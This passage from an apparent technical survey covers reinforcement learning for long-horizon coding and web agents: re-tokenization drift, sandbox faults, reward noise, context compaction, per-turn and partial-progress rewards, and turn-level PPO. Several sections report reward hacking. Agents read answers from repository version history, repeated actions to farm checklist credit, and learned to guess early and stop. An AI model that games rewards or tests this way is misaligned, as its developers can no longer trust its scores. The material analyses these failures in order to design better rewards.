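The usual fix is to keep the original token IDs throughout. The KwaiKAT team bypasses the chat interface and sends each request directly to the generation software. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system that carries the IDs of earlier responses from turn to turn and tokenizes only new messages from the environment. Yang and colleagues checked 1,402 samples after a similar fix and found no drift in any token that contributed to the loss. Trajectories in their main run averaged only about 10 to 21 turns, so this result doesn't show whether the fix works at 200 turns.

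When the harness sends text instead of tokens, re-tokenizing the history can produce different tokens from those the model sampled. The training software can put the original tokens back wherever the text matches. He et al. object that the model generated its next response from the re-tokenized history, so restoring the old tokens pairs that response with a history the model never received. They join two turns only if the tokens match exactly, and otherwise start a new training sample. In their coding runs, only 36% of attempts remained a single sample, and the average attempt became 2.4 samples.

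Matching messages too loosely can do more damage than drift. *Miles v0.1* (2026), on a training system from RadixArk, describes an optional setting that compares only the speaker and visible text of each message and ignores tool calls. Two turns with no visible text but different commands then count as the same turn, and the training record can contain a command the agent never issued, without any error message.

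### The KAT-Coder audit

Recording tokens accurately is of little use if the sandbox returns the wrong result. The KwaiKAT team discovered this during early training of KAT-Coder-V2, the predecessor of V2.5. Some runs crashed, but more often the reward rose very slowly. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it and trying new variants. It then audited a sample of early trajectories and found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

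*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* gives these figures for the faults and their repair:

| Fault | Cause | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox errors overall | Several | About 16% | Below 2% |
| Attempts lost to timeouts | Disks about 95% full, with almost constant clean-up | 6–7% of attempts | Below 1% |
| Wrong test results | Sandbox settings that overrode system settings | 6–7% of samples | Below 1% |
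| Re-tokenization drift | Converting tokens to text and back | About 40% of samples at around 200 turns | Removed by sending requests directly |

In the worst cases, one misalignment at the sandbox boundary left the agent with empty observations for about 40 steps, so its final reward was a poor measure of the quality of its decisions.

After the repairs, collapses became about ten times less frequent. The sandbox is therefore a plausible cause of many of the earlier collapses, but the drop does not show how many it caused. Over the same period, the KwaiKAT team increased the number of training samples and introduced more detailed supervision. V2.5 also added training across several harnesses, a new reward scheme and a changed critic. The team did not test the repairs alone by running the old recipe in the repaired sandbox. It reports the improvement only as "approximately an order of magnitude",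 without the number of runs or collapses.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) offers a somewhat closer comparison, from agents trained in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Before its developers made the environment reliable, training runs levelled off at a score of about 47. Afterwards, comparable training recipes reached 73 to 74 under the same evaluation. This supports the KwaiKAT team's view that sandbox faults can look like a failure of the algorithm, although the comparison covers final scores, not how often training collapsed.

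### What a 6% error rate does to the reward

A small error rate does the most damage when real successes are rare. Suppose an agent solves 5% of its tasks, and the tests return the wrong result for a random 6% of attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and 950 fail, but the tests mark 3 of the successes as failures and 57 of the failures as successes. The training software receives 104 reported successes, and 57 of them, or 55%, are false.

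For a true success rate p and an error rate f, the false share of apparent successes is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+(1-f)p}$$

If 6% of failed attempts are wrongly recorded as successes, about 20% of the recorded successes are false when the agent solves 20% of its tasks, but only about 6% are false when it solves half of them. A team that tests its sandbox only on easy tasks could therefore miss a problem that is serious on hard ones.

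The example assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. The KwaiKAT team describes its corrupted results as flipped rewards but does not say how many flipped in each direction. If a faulty test setup only rejected correct solutions, it would produce no false successes.

Random errors are also less harmful than the 55% suggests. If the true reward of an attempt is R, the average recorded reward is

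$$\mathbb{E}[R']=(1-f)R+f(1-R)=f+(1-2f)R$$

The constant f acts like a baseline, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged. The factor 1 − 2f is 0.88, so the average policy gradient keeps its direction but shrinks by 12%. The variance of the reward roughly doubles, from 0.048 to 0.093. If noise in the gradient grows in proportion to this variance, then with both effects training needs about 2.5 times as many attempts for an equally clear signal.

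GRPO has an additional problem with tasks that the agent cannot yet solve. A group of eight failures should produce no update. With a 6% error rate, 39% of such groups contain at least one false success. A single false success in a group gets an advantage of +2.65, so the update reinforces every token of a failed attempt.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) points out that false zeros from real faults often correlate with the agent's behaviour, so they bias what it learns. For example, a coding agent that runs the full test suite before submitting may hit a memory limit more often than one that submits without testing. If every crash counts as a failure, the policy learns to test less, and collecting more data reinforces this mistake.

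False successes can be systematic too. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that its grading software applied the reference solution in 2.5% of cases, so the agent could pass regardless of what it had done. Agents also found answers in the repository's version history, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5% before the developers hid it. Training will make this behaviour more common because the reward favours it.

### Which failures to leave out

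*ClawGym II* (2026) describes leaving attempts with a sandbox crash out of both the advantage calculation and the update. With GRPO, these attempts need to be excluded before the group average is computed, because a crash counted as 0 distorts the advantages of the valid attempts even if the crashed attempt contributes no gradient. *GLM-5* describes filling the resulting gaps with copies of valid attempts if more than half of the group is valid, and discarding the whole group otherwise.

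The training software must first determine whether the agent caused a failure. If the agent writes an infinite loop and runs out of time, that is a real failure and should get a reward of 0. If an overloaded server causes the same timeout, the attempt should not count. *Explore More, Drift Less* tries to separate the two, but reports no known exact method for cases where the agent can run arbitrary code inside the environment's own processes.

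Leaving attempts out can also bias the training data. Yang and colleagues start 560 attempts, keep the first 512 to finish and cancel the rest to avoid waiting for the slowest. The cancelled attempts come disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task, so the agent gets less training on the long trajectories it most needs to learn from.

### Attempts that outgrow the context window

The model's input length is limited, so many harnesses use *compaction*. When the history approaches the limit, the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier turns, and the agent continues from there.

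Suppose the coding agent compacts its history after finding the parser. Its next edit then depends on the summary and perhaps a few recent turns, not the full text of the search. The training software cannot join the text from before and after compaction into one continuous sequence, because the model did not have that whole sequence as input when it wrote the edit. It has to store the attempt as separate *segments*, each with the input the model actually had. Sub-agents and re-tokenization drift can split an attempt in the same way.

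When an attempt is split into several samples, it is unclear whether GRPO should average rewards over attempts or over samples. He et al. give an example with two attempts at the same task, where one succeeds and becomes three samples, and the other fails and remains one. The average reward is 1/2 over attempts and 3/4 over samples. Before any division by the standard deviation, averaging over samples therefore lowers the advantage of the success from 0.5 to 0.25 and that of the failure from −0.5 to −0.75, only because the successful attempt was split. Among existing training systems, slime and AReaL average over samples, while Polar and verl Uni-Agent average over attempts.

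Averaging over attempts keeps the baseline from changing when an attempt splits into segments, but the baseline still estimates the policy's chance of success from the beginning of the task, not from the start of each segment. A segment that starts with an accurate summary and a nearly finished repair has a much better chance than one that starts with a misleading summary. A critic can account for this difference because it takes the segment's input into account. This is one of the KwaiKAT team's reasons for using PPO.

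The weight of each segment in the loss is a separate choice. He and colleagues first averaged the loss over all tokens, which can make training unstable when a batch contains many long failures. With this averaging, their coding agent's best validation score fell from 35.0% to 33.1% when they switched from sample-level to attempt-level advantages. It rose to 38.2% when they also gave every attempt equal weight in the loss, regardless of its length or number of samples. These results compare individual training runs, so differences of a few points are only suggestive.

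### Training an agent to summarize its own work

A bad summary can harm the rest of the trajectory. In one of Yang and colleagues' training campaigns, 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because the requested length did not fit the available context. The harness used a short fragment of the history instead, and the agents repeated work they had already completed.

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much summary quality matters by keeping the coding agent fixed and changing only the model that summarized its history. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, so the paper used PPO to train one policy to do both the coding and the summarizing.

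When fewer than 10,240 tokens of context remain, the software prompts the policy to write a summary. The agent then continues with the system prompt, the summary and its last two turns. This can happen up to three times per attempt, so a context window of 80,000 tokens allows a total budget of up to 320,000 tokens. The summary tokens have a mask of 1, like any other action, and every segment receives the final reward of the attempt. Good summaries receive no separate reward.

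Summaries are much shorter than the stretches of work between them. If training averages the loss within each segment and then across segments, a token in a 1,000-token summary has 20 times the weight of a token in a 20,000-token stretch of work. An attempt with more segments also gets more weight in total. Li and colleagues average over all the policy's tokens in the batch instead, so each token counts equally.

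They also change GAE. Computing it separately for each segment places the final reward at the end of every segment, as if the first summary had led to success immediately. To correct for this, they multiply the advantages in segment s by a factor that depends on how much the policy wrote afterwards:

$$\hat A_{s,i}=(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\,\hat A^{\text{local}}_{s,i}$$

Here i is the token's position within the segment, the local advantage is ordinary GAE computed on that segment alone, and N is the number of tokens the policy wrote in later segments. Li and colleagues set γ to 1 and λ to 1 − 1/(1.5l), where l is the length of the response. If l is 30,000 and the policy wrote 20,000 tokens after the segment, the factor is about 0.64. If λ were 1, the factor would also be 1 and the correction would have no effect.

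This approximation gives the final reward the right discount, but it also shrinks the contribution of the critic's predictions within the earlier segment, which exact GAE would not shrink. Computing GAE exactly requires passing information from later segments to earlier ones, which Li and colleagues avoid so they can process segments in parallel.

They trained two models, GLM-4.7-Flash with 30 billion parameters and GLM-4.5-Air with 106 billion. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with compaction switched on during every test:

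| Training | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| PPO without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| CompactionRL, summaries excluded from the loss | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

CompactionRL improved on the starting models by 5.5 and 6.7 points for Flash and by 6.6 and 4.9 points for Air. Part of that gain comes from reinforcement learning in general. For Air, CompactionRL beat ordinary PPO by 3.9 and 2.6 points. For Flash, ordinary PPO did better with compaction switched off, scoring 52.5% and 16.9%, and CompactionRL beat those scores by 3.5 and 3.3 points.

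These figures come from the latest version of the paper. The first version of *CompactionRL* (2026), posted in July, reported 66.8% and 24.5% for Air, with gains of 7.0 and 3.1 points. The 4.9-point change on Terminal-Bench amounts to only about four of its 89 tasks. The SWE-bench scores cover a random 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

Both adjustments seem to matter. Without the token-level average, Air scored 60.0% and 21.3%, almost the same as before training. Without the GAE correction, it scored 63.0% and 22.5%. Li and colleagues compared averaging over tokens only with averaging over segments, so the first result does not necessarily contradict He and colleagues, who found averaging over tokens unstable. It is unclear whether averaging over tokens or giving each attempt equal weight works better with PPO, because Li and colleagues did not test equal weighting and He and colleagues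 used GRPO.

A larger context window was not an adequate substitute for compaction. Ordinary PPO with a window of 160,000 tokens in training and testing brought Air to 64.0% on SWE-bench and 22.1% on Terminal-Bench. The CompactionRL model had partly specialized in working from its own summaries, and when Li and colleagues tested it with a single window of that size, it fell to 61.8% on SWE-bench and 24.2% on Terminal-Bench.

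The result is encouraging but limited evidence of stability. Li and colleagues trained Flash for 180 steps and Air for 100, and report similar performance when they repeated CompactionRL with two random seeds. A few successful runs of that length don't rule out late collapses like those of Search-R1, most of which came after step 200.

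## Getting a learning signal from one reward at the end

Suppose a task has 50 necessary steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It completes the task in 0.95⁵⁰ of its attempts, or about 7.7%. With 200 steps the success rate is 0.0035%, or one attempt in about 28,500. The last column of the table gives the chance that a GRPO group of 16 attempts contains no success at all:

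| Reliability per step | Necessary steps | Attempts that succeed | Groups of 16 without a success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 50 | 7.7% | 28% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 0.0035% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 61% | almost none |
| 0.99 | 200 | 13% | 10% |

A group without a success adds nothing to the update, because every advantage is 0. A critic doesn't help if its training data contain only failures, because it learns to predict 0 everywhere and the advantages are again 0.

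This calculation is too pessimistic for agents that can repair their mistakes. A coding agent that makes a bad edit can usually run a test and try again, whereas one wrong push in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban can make the task impossible. But successes are still rare in practice. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled groups of attempts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on several long-horizon tasks. Of these attempts, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups contained no success.

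### Starting from a policy that sometimes succeeds

The most direct remedy is to make the policy more reliable before reinforcement learning begins. Over 200 steps, raising the per-step success probability from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the success rate of the whole trajectory by about 3,800.

A *supervised warm start* trains the model to imitate successful trajectories. If the model never solves a task, those trajectories have to come from elsewhere. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes generating them by giving the agent hints about what to inspect or verify, without revealing the solution. On tasks the model had never solved, hints raised the pass rate to roughly 20%. Since the agent won't have hints in real use, the KwaiKAT team keeps the verified code change and generates a new trajectory that reaches it from the original task description. The team discards trajectories that fail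 the tests or leak the hint.

Warm-starting a model by imitating another model's correct trajectories can also make it worse. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to imitate mathematics solutions written by Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 21.0% on the training problems but fell from 51.0% to 9.8% on the AIME 2025 competition. GRPO from the same starting point raised the AIME score to 56.0%.

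In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter agents by reinforcement learning alone, and their success rate in the science simulator SciWorld rose from 1.5% to 50.5%. Even if an agent succeeds in only 3% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 39% of the time.

Task selection makes better use of the successes that do occur. If the agent solves a task with probability p, the standard deviation of its reward is

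$$\sigma_R=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is largest at p = 0.5 and zero for tasks that the agent always solves or never solves. In *TSR*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) generated 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks before every update and kept only the four tasks with the widest spread of rewards. This filter removes most groups without a signal from the update, but it produces no new successes. The hardest tasks stay out of training until practice on other tasks makes them solvable.

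### Lengthening the interaction gradually

A team can also limit the number of turns at first and raise the limit as the agent improves. Xi and colleagues tried this with an agent that answers questions using a search engine. With a limit of 5 turns, training was stable but the reward levelled off. With a limit of 10 turns from the start, the reward rose faster at first but then collapsed. The agent had begun to repeat itself and take unnecessary actions.

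The ScalingInter-RL method limits trajectories to 5 turns at first, then raises the limit to 8 and then 10, with 100 updates at each stage. It reached a higher reward than training with either fixed limit and did not collapse. A short limit keeps early trajectories simple and reduces gradient noise, which grows with the horizon.

ScalingInter-RL raised final success rates modestly compared with ordinary training, from 34.0% to 38.25% on the search tasks, from 22% to 26% on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena and from 89% to 91% in the crafting game TextCraft. Judging from the percentages, the test sets had 400, 50 and 100 tasks, so the gains on WebArena and TextCraft amount to two tasks each.

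A later version of *AgentGym-RL* provides better evidence for the search agent. It tests seven schedules with different turn limits and stage lengths, and all of them score higher (36.8% to 39.1%) than ordinary training (34.0%). The best schedule raised the limit from 5 turns to 10 and then 15. These runs used GRPO, which has no critic, so they don't show how changing the limit would affect one.

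The method needs some tasks that the agent can finish within the short turn limits used early in training. If a bug takes at least 50 turns to fix, a limit of 5 turns guarantees a reward of 0. Golubev and colleagues used a milder version of this idea, doubling their coding agent's token limit partway through training. The published ScalingInter-RL schedules for search tasks stop at 15 turns, so they don't show whether raising the limit gradually prevents collapse at 200 turns.

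### Searching for better trajectories

Djuhera and colleagues use extra computation to find successes while the agent is acting. Their version of beam search keeps two partial trajectories. At each turn, the policy proposes a total of four actions across the two, and the software executes them, scores the results and keeps the best two. This takes about twice as many environment steps as ordinary sampling. They also tested best-of-N, which generates 32 complete attempts and keeps the 16 with the highest rewards, and lookahead, which plays out a short continuation of each proposed action before choosing one.

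The score that guides the search can differ from the training reward. In FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid) and WebShop (a simulated online shop), the search uses an estimate of progress, but the policy update uses only the original task reward. A misleading estimate can therefore waste the search or skew the training data, but the policy gets no direct reward for a high estimate.

The table gives average success rates over three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. All the trained versions also used the task filter:

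| Training | Sokoban (PPO) | FrozenLake (GRPO) | WebShop (GRPO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.0% | 12.7% | 3.0% |
| Task filter only | 43.7% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Best-of-N | 47.7% | 51.0% | 73.3% |
| Lookahead | 49.5% | 57.0% | 82.3% |
| Beam search | 52.3% | 60.7% | 85.3% |

More sampling alone does not explain the gains. On FrozenLake, generating four times as many ordinary attempts raised success only from 48.7% to 49.8%.

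Too much search made the agent worse. On FrozenLake, success fell to 53.8% when the software kept 20 partial trajectories and to 45.1% when it kept 30, which was below the result without search. With wider search, the surviving trajectories look less like what the policy would do on its own, and the importance ratio does not account for the alternatives the software discarded. A critic trained on these trajectories would also tend to overestimate the policy's chance of success without search.

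The experiments are better evidence of higher scores than of greater stability. Djuhera and colleagues checked their Sokoban runs for spikes in gradient size, a warning sign of collapse, and found none with any method, including the one without search. Their agents also had at most 10 turns. For a coding agent, trying four commands from the same point would require four copies of the sandbox, including its files and running processes.

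A more efficient way to find successes is to vary the agent's overall plan. In *StraTA*, by Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), the policy writes several strategies for a task and makes several attempts with each. A strategy's reward is the average reward of its best attempts, so a good plan still gets credit when some attempts carry it out badly. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method reached 84.2% on WebShop.

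### Rewards at each turn

Search still produces no signal if every attempt fails and the only reward is for success. Intermediate rewards can provide one. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, compared three ways of placing rewards when training a search agent with PPO. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter model with at most four turns, and a larger language model judged the quality of each turn:

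| Placement | Last token of each earlier turn | Last token of the attempt | Correct answers, average of seven datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | 0 | Outcome | 43.2% |
| Merged | 0 | Outcome plus all turn rewards | 42.9% |
| Per turn (MT-PPO) | Reward for that turn | Outcome | 44.7% |

With per-turn rewards, the temporal-difference term at the end of each earlier turn includes that turn's reward, and GAE works as before. The merged and per-turn placements can give an attempt the same total reward. If the discount factor were 1 and the critic were exact, they would also give identical advantages, because under the merged placement the critic's prediction would rise as soon as the agent earned a reward that was due later. The per-turn placement can help in practice because the critic doesn't have to learn to predict rewards the agent has already earned.

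The gain over outcome-only rewards was 1.5 percentage points, which probably understates the benefit, because some of the other PPO runs collapsed and Wei, Zeng and colleagues used the last stable version of the agent from those runs. Across five runs per method, agents trained with per-turn rewards kept improving, while the alternatives varied widely and sometimes got worse. The per-turn agent also used the correct format in 99.9% of its answers, compared with 89.5% for outcome-only rewards, so part of its advantage may come from the grading software being able to read more of its answers.

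The difference was larger in a two-turn task with GRPO. With only the outcome reward, the agent stopped using the search tool and answered no validation questions correctly, although the model had scored 4.7% before training. The agent scored 33.5% with merged rewards and 50.1% with per-turn rewards. But the per-turn version of GRPO samples a new group of actions from every state, so the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the number of turns. With groups of 8, a four-turn task would need 8³, or 512, trajectories. PPO avoids this because the critic supplies a baseline for each state.

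Calling a judge at every turn is expensive. Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead have a language model write a checklist, or *rubric*, for each type of task before training. An agent earns credit for finding relevant information or completing a required operation, and loses credit for invalid actions. People and a language model reviewed failed attempts and found useful signals of this kind in 72.2% of the actions.

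An agent rewarded for satisfying checklist items could repeat one useful action to earn the same credit again. TRCA therefore adds a second reward that counts each item only the first time the agent satisfies it. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the first reward still counts repeats. With a 7-billion-parameter model, TRCA scored 6.0% to 12.6% higher on WebShop than competing methods.

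### Credit for partial progress

Progressive point matching, from Fu and colleagues, measures how far the agent has got towards a known solution, whereas per-turn judges assess whether an action looks useful. A language model extracts a list of intermediate results, called *reasoning points*, from one reference solution, with the final goal as the last point. For the time-zone bug, the list might be finding the parser, reproducing the crash, identifying the missing check, writing the fix and passing the tests.

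If φ(s) is the number of points the agent has reached by state s, the reward for a segment of the trajectory is the increase in φ:

$$\hat r_k=\phi(s_{k+1})-\phi(s_k)$$

The rewards add up to the number of points reached by the end. Repeating a step earns no reward, because φ doesn't rise a second time.

A simple count would penalize agents that find a better route. An agent might fix the bug without reproducing the crash and earn fewer points than one that followed the reference solution but failed. Fu and colleagues avoid this with *shortcutting*, which counts a point as reached once the agent has reached every point that depends on it. Every point leads to the goal, so an agent that reaches the goal by any route earns all n points. If some policy can always reach the goal, the maximum expected reward is n, and only policies that always reach the goal achieve it. The best policies are then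 the same as under the sparse reward.

The argument for exponential savings compares the average gradient with its noise. Suppose the agent reaches each of n points with probability p, once it has reached the points before it. The chance of success is P = pⁿ. With only a final reward, the average signal shrinks in proportion to P, but the noise shrinks only in proportion to √P. Their ratio is therefore about √P, and the number of attempts needed for a given clarity grows as 1/P. Under the conditions of their theorem, Fu and colleagues' results compare as follows:

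| Reward | Signal divided by noise | Growth in attempts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | pⁿᐟ² | p⁻ⁿ |
| Share of points reached, applied to the whole attempt | 1/√n | n |
| New points, applied to the turn that reached them | At least 1/log n | At most (log n)² |

With p = 0.95 and 200 points, these growth factors are about 28,500, 200 and 28, ignoring constants. The savings are smaller when the agent is already more reliable. At p = 0.99, the factor for outcome-only rewards falls to about 7.

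Experiments support the main prediction. In tasks made of several arithmetic puzzles or a sequence of matrix operations, the advantage over sparse rewards grew with the number of steps. Fu and colleagues then tested GSM-Infinite, a set of artificial mathematics problems in which n measures the length of the chain of reasoning. A Gemini model judged which points each attempt had reached. These are the success rates after training on 400 million tokens:

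| Reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical soundness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points, one total per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Segment-level credit did slightly worse than rewarding only the final answer on the shortest problems, but far better on longer ones. It also let a model improve on competition problems it had failed in all 16 trial attempts. On a more ordinary set of mathematics problems, the results were mixed. It scored higher than GRPO on the HMMT 2025 competition (37.9% versus 35.4%) but lower on AIME (53.5% versus 56.0%).

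These are reasoning tasks, and Fu and colleagues leave agentic coding to future work. Their method assumes that an agent never loses progress, which makes sense for a proof, where a lemma stays proved, but a coding agent can find the right fix and then delete it.

### When partial credit teaches the wrong goal

Rewards for partial progress can favour a policy that never finishes the task. Suppose there are five points, each worth 1, and the last is the goal. One approach always reaches the first four points but never the goal, so it earns 4. A riskier approach reaches all five half the time and none otherwise, so it earns 2.5 on average. The sparse reward favours the riskier approach, 0.5 to 0, but point matching favours the one that never reaches the goal. Fu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case, because neither approach reaches the goal with certainty.

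An older technique, *potential-based shaping*, avoids this problem by removing the credit for partial progress when the attempt ends, so the total always equals the original reward. But if every attempt fails, every total is again 0, and GRPO has no differences to learn from. Point matching lets failed attempts keep their credit, which provides a signal when sparse rewards don't but also creates the risk.

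The experiments show that this concern is more than theoretical. On GSM-Infinite with n = 8, rewarding segments for being logically sound cut the success rate to less than half of what the final answer alone achieved. An argument can be logical at every step without getting any closer to the answer. In the search experiments of Wei, Zeng and colleagues, two other PPO methods with turn rewards, StepSearch and PPR, scored 37.3% and 39.3%, below the 43.2% for outcome-only PPO. (The PPR figure comes from its own paper, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap.)

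Wei, Zeng and colleagues also split trajectories into separate turns and trained on each turn as a complete task. These agents often earned high turn rewards but low final rewards. The split version scored 33.5% with only the outcome reward, and adding turn rewards lowered its score to 29.3%. Their successful method also used turn rewards, but GAE could still carry the value of later results back to earlier turns. Turn rewards seem much safer when each turn also gets credit for what follows.

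Outcome rewards can also teach bad habits. On very hard mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues trained one model with a limit of 4,000 tokens and another with 8,000, both with point matching. The model with the longer limit learned to guess early and stop, and it did worse in a later test with 16,000 tokens. They suspect pressure to finish within the limit caused this. The 4,000-token model never solved a problem during training, so its whole signal came from intermediate points and nothing rewarded it for rushing to an answer.

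A team can test a progress measure before training with it. Fu and colleagues put longer and longer parts of the reference solution in the model's prompt and checked whether the measure rose with the model's success rate. Their final judge had a rank correlation of 0.856 with the success rate, compared with 0.768 for a standard rubric prompt. This test can miss loopholes that appear only after the policy has learned to raise the score without making progress. Rewarding such false progress has much the same effect as the false successes from a faulty sandbox.

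### KAT-Coder's rewards for failed attempts

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a reward that gives the most weight to the task score. An attempt gets the full score only if it passes both the tests that reveal the bug and the tests that already passed. Failed attempts can earn smaller rewards for finding the right files and for passing some of the tests.

The file reward is an F₂ score, which combines precision P, the share of retrieved files that are relevant, with recall R, the share of relevant files that the agent retrieved:

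$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

The reward favours recall. If a bug involves two files, an agent that opens ten files including both of them scores 0.56, the same as an agent that opens one of the two and nothing else. This suits a coding agent, which can ignore irrelevant files but cannot fix a bug in a file it never finds.

Rewarding the share of tests passed can train the agent to leave the code alone. Suppose a project has 95 tests that already pass and 5 that fail because of the bug. If all tests counted equally, an agent that changed nothing would score 95%, while one that fixed 4 of the failing tests but broke 10 others would score 89%. Counting only newly passed tests and subtracting for newly broken ones would avoid this.

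The size of the failure rewards matters too. If a failed attempt can earn at most c and a success earns 1, an approach that succeeds more often than c earns more on average than one that only collects partial credit. With c = 0.2, a success rate above 20% is enough, but in the five-point example c is 0.8.

With GRPO, however, giving partial rewards a small weight doesn't keep their effect small when every attempt in a group fails. If four failed attempts earn 0.12, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, dividing by the standard deviation gives the first an advantage of +1.73, the same as a real success among three failures would get. PPO doesn't rescale rewards within each group, so a small reward for a failed attempt stays small relative to a success in the same batch.

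KAT-Coder's other rewards depend on how the agent behaves. Penalties for repeated text, malformed tool calls and leftover debugging files apply whether or not the agent succeeds. A separate judge model checks the whole trajectory against a rubric, which includes whether the agent reproduced the bug and ran the relevant tests after its fix. The KwaiKAT team trained this judge on human annotations and penalized it for reporting violations that had not occurred.

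The reward rose steadily during KAT-Coder-V2.5's training, but this is weak evidence that the failure rewards helped, because the team made several other changes at the same time.

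## Choosing whether an action is a token, a turn or a whole response

PPO has to divide the credit for any reward among actions. So far an action has meant a single token, but a sandbox reacts only to complete commands. A team can therefore treat a whole turn, or even everything the policy writes during an attempt, as one action.

The unit of action affects where the critic makes its predictions, how much text shares one advantage, and how much text PPO clips together. A method can mix units, for example by sharing one advantage across a turn while clipping each token separately.

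### One trajectory, three units

Suppose the coding agent fixes the time-zone bug in two very short turns. It writes the three tokens "search", "parse" and "date", and the sandbox returns the matching lines. It then writes "edit" and "submit", and the tests pass. The predictions and ratios below are invented, with λ = 0 and no discounting:

| Token | Critic's prediction before it | Importance ratio | Advantage, token as action | Advantage, turn as action | Advantage, whole attempt as action |
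| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| search | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| parse | 0.30 | 1.10 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| date | 0.28 | 1.10 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| edit | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| submit | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

If each token is an action, the critic predicts before every token, and "date" gets most of the first turn's credit because the prediction jumps when the matching lines arrive. If each turn is an action, only the predictions at the start of each turn (0.25 and 0.60) matter. If the whole attempt is one action, only the first prediction matters, and every token gets the same credit, 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

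The choice of unit also determines which tokens PPO clips. With the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, token-level clipping removes only "submit" from the update. The ratio of a turn is the product of its tokens' ratios, which is 1.33 for the first turn and 1.17 for the second, so turn-level clipping removes the whole first turn and keeps the second. The ratio for the whole attempt is 1.56, so response-level clipping removes every token.

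Within each turn, the token-level advantages add up to the turn-level one (0.05 − 0.02 + 0.32 = 0.35), because the intermediate predictions cancel. *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result: treating tokens or turns as actions gives the same policy gradient on average if the advantages are exact and the discounting matches. The log-probability of a turn is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so both versions adjust the same token probabilities.

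The choice therefore matters only because of clipping and because advantages have to be estimated in practice. Zhang and colleagues also derive limits on the estimation error, with less bias but more variance for turns. The difference in bias disappears when the discount factor is 1, as is common for language agents, and λ is below 1, because both limits on the bias then equal twice the critic's largest error.

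The choice also matters in practice because λ shrinks the weights once per action. If each action is a turn rather than a token, λ = 0.95 covers about 20 turns instead of about 20 tokens.

### Turn-PPO

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats each turn as a single action. The critic estimates value once per turn, after it receives the environment's reply and before the policy starts generating. The whole turn gets one advantage and one clipped ratio.

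They argue that token-level training makes the critic learn two very different kinds of step. Each step within a turn adds one token, while a step between turns adds a whole block of text from the environment, which makes the critic's predictions less accurate.

They tested Turn-PPO in WebShop, where the agent had to buy a product within about ten actions, and in Sokoban. The table gives the average reward, which has a different scale in each environment:

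| Environment and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

GRPO crashed in three of the five settings and token-level PPO crashed in none, so the critic seems to have mattered more for stability than the unit of action. Turn-PPO has the highest score in every row, but its lead over token-level PPO on WebShop is only 0.01 to 0.03, with no measure of variation between training runs. Its lead on Sokoban is much larger, at 19% and 29%. All the runs lasted only 100 or 200 updates.

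Turn-PPO clipped a much larger share of the data than token-level PPO did, because a turn's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If a turn has 100 tokens and each becomes 0.2% more likely, the turn's ratio is 1.22, already outside the usual clipping range. Li and colleagues consider this a benefit, because the policy stops learning from turns whose probability has shifted too far. But some of Turn-PPO's improvement could come from more cautious updates rather than better advantage estimates, and their experiments don't separate the two.

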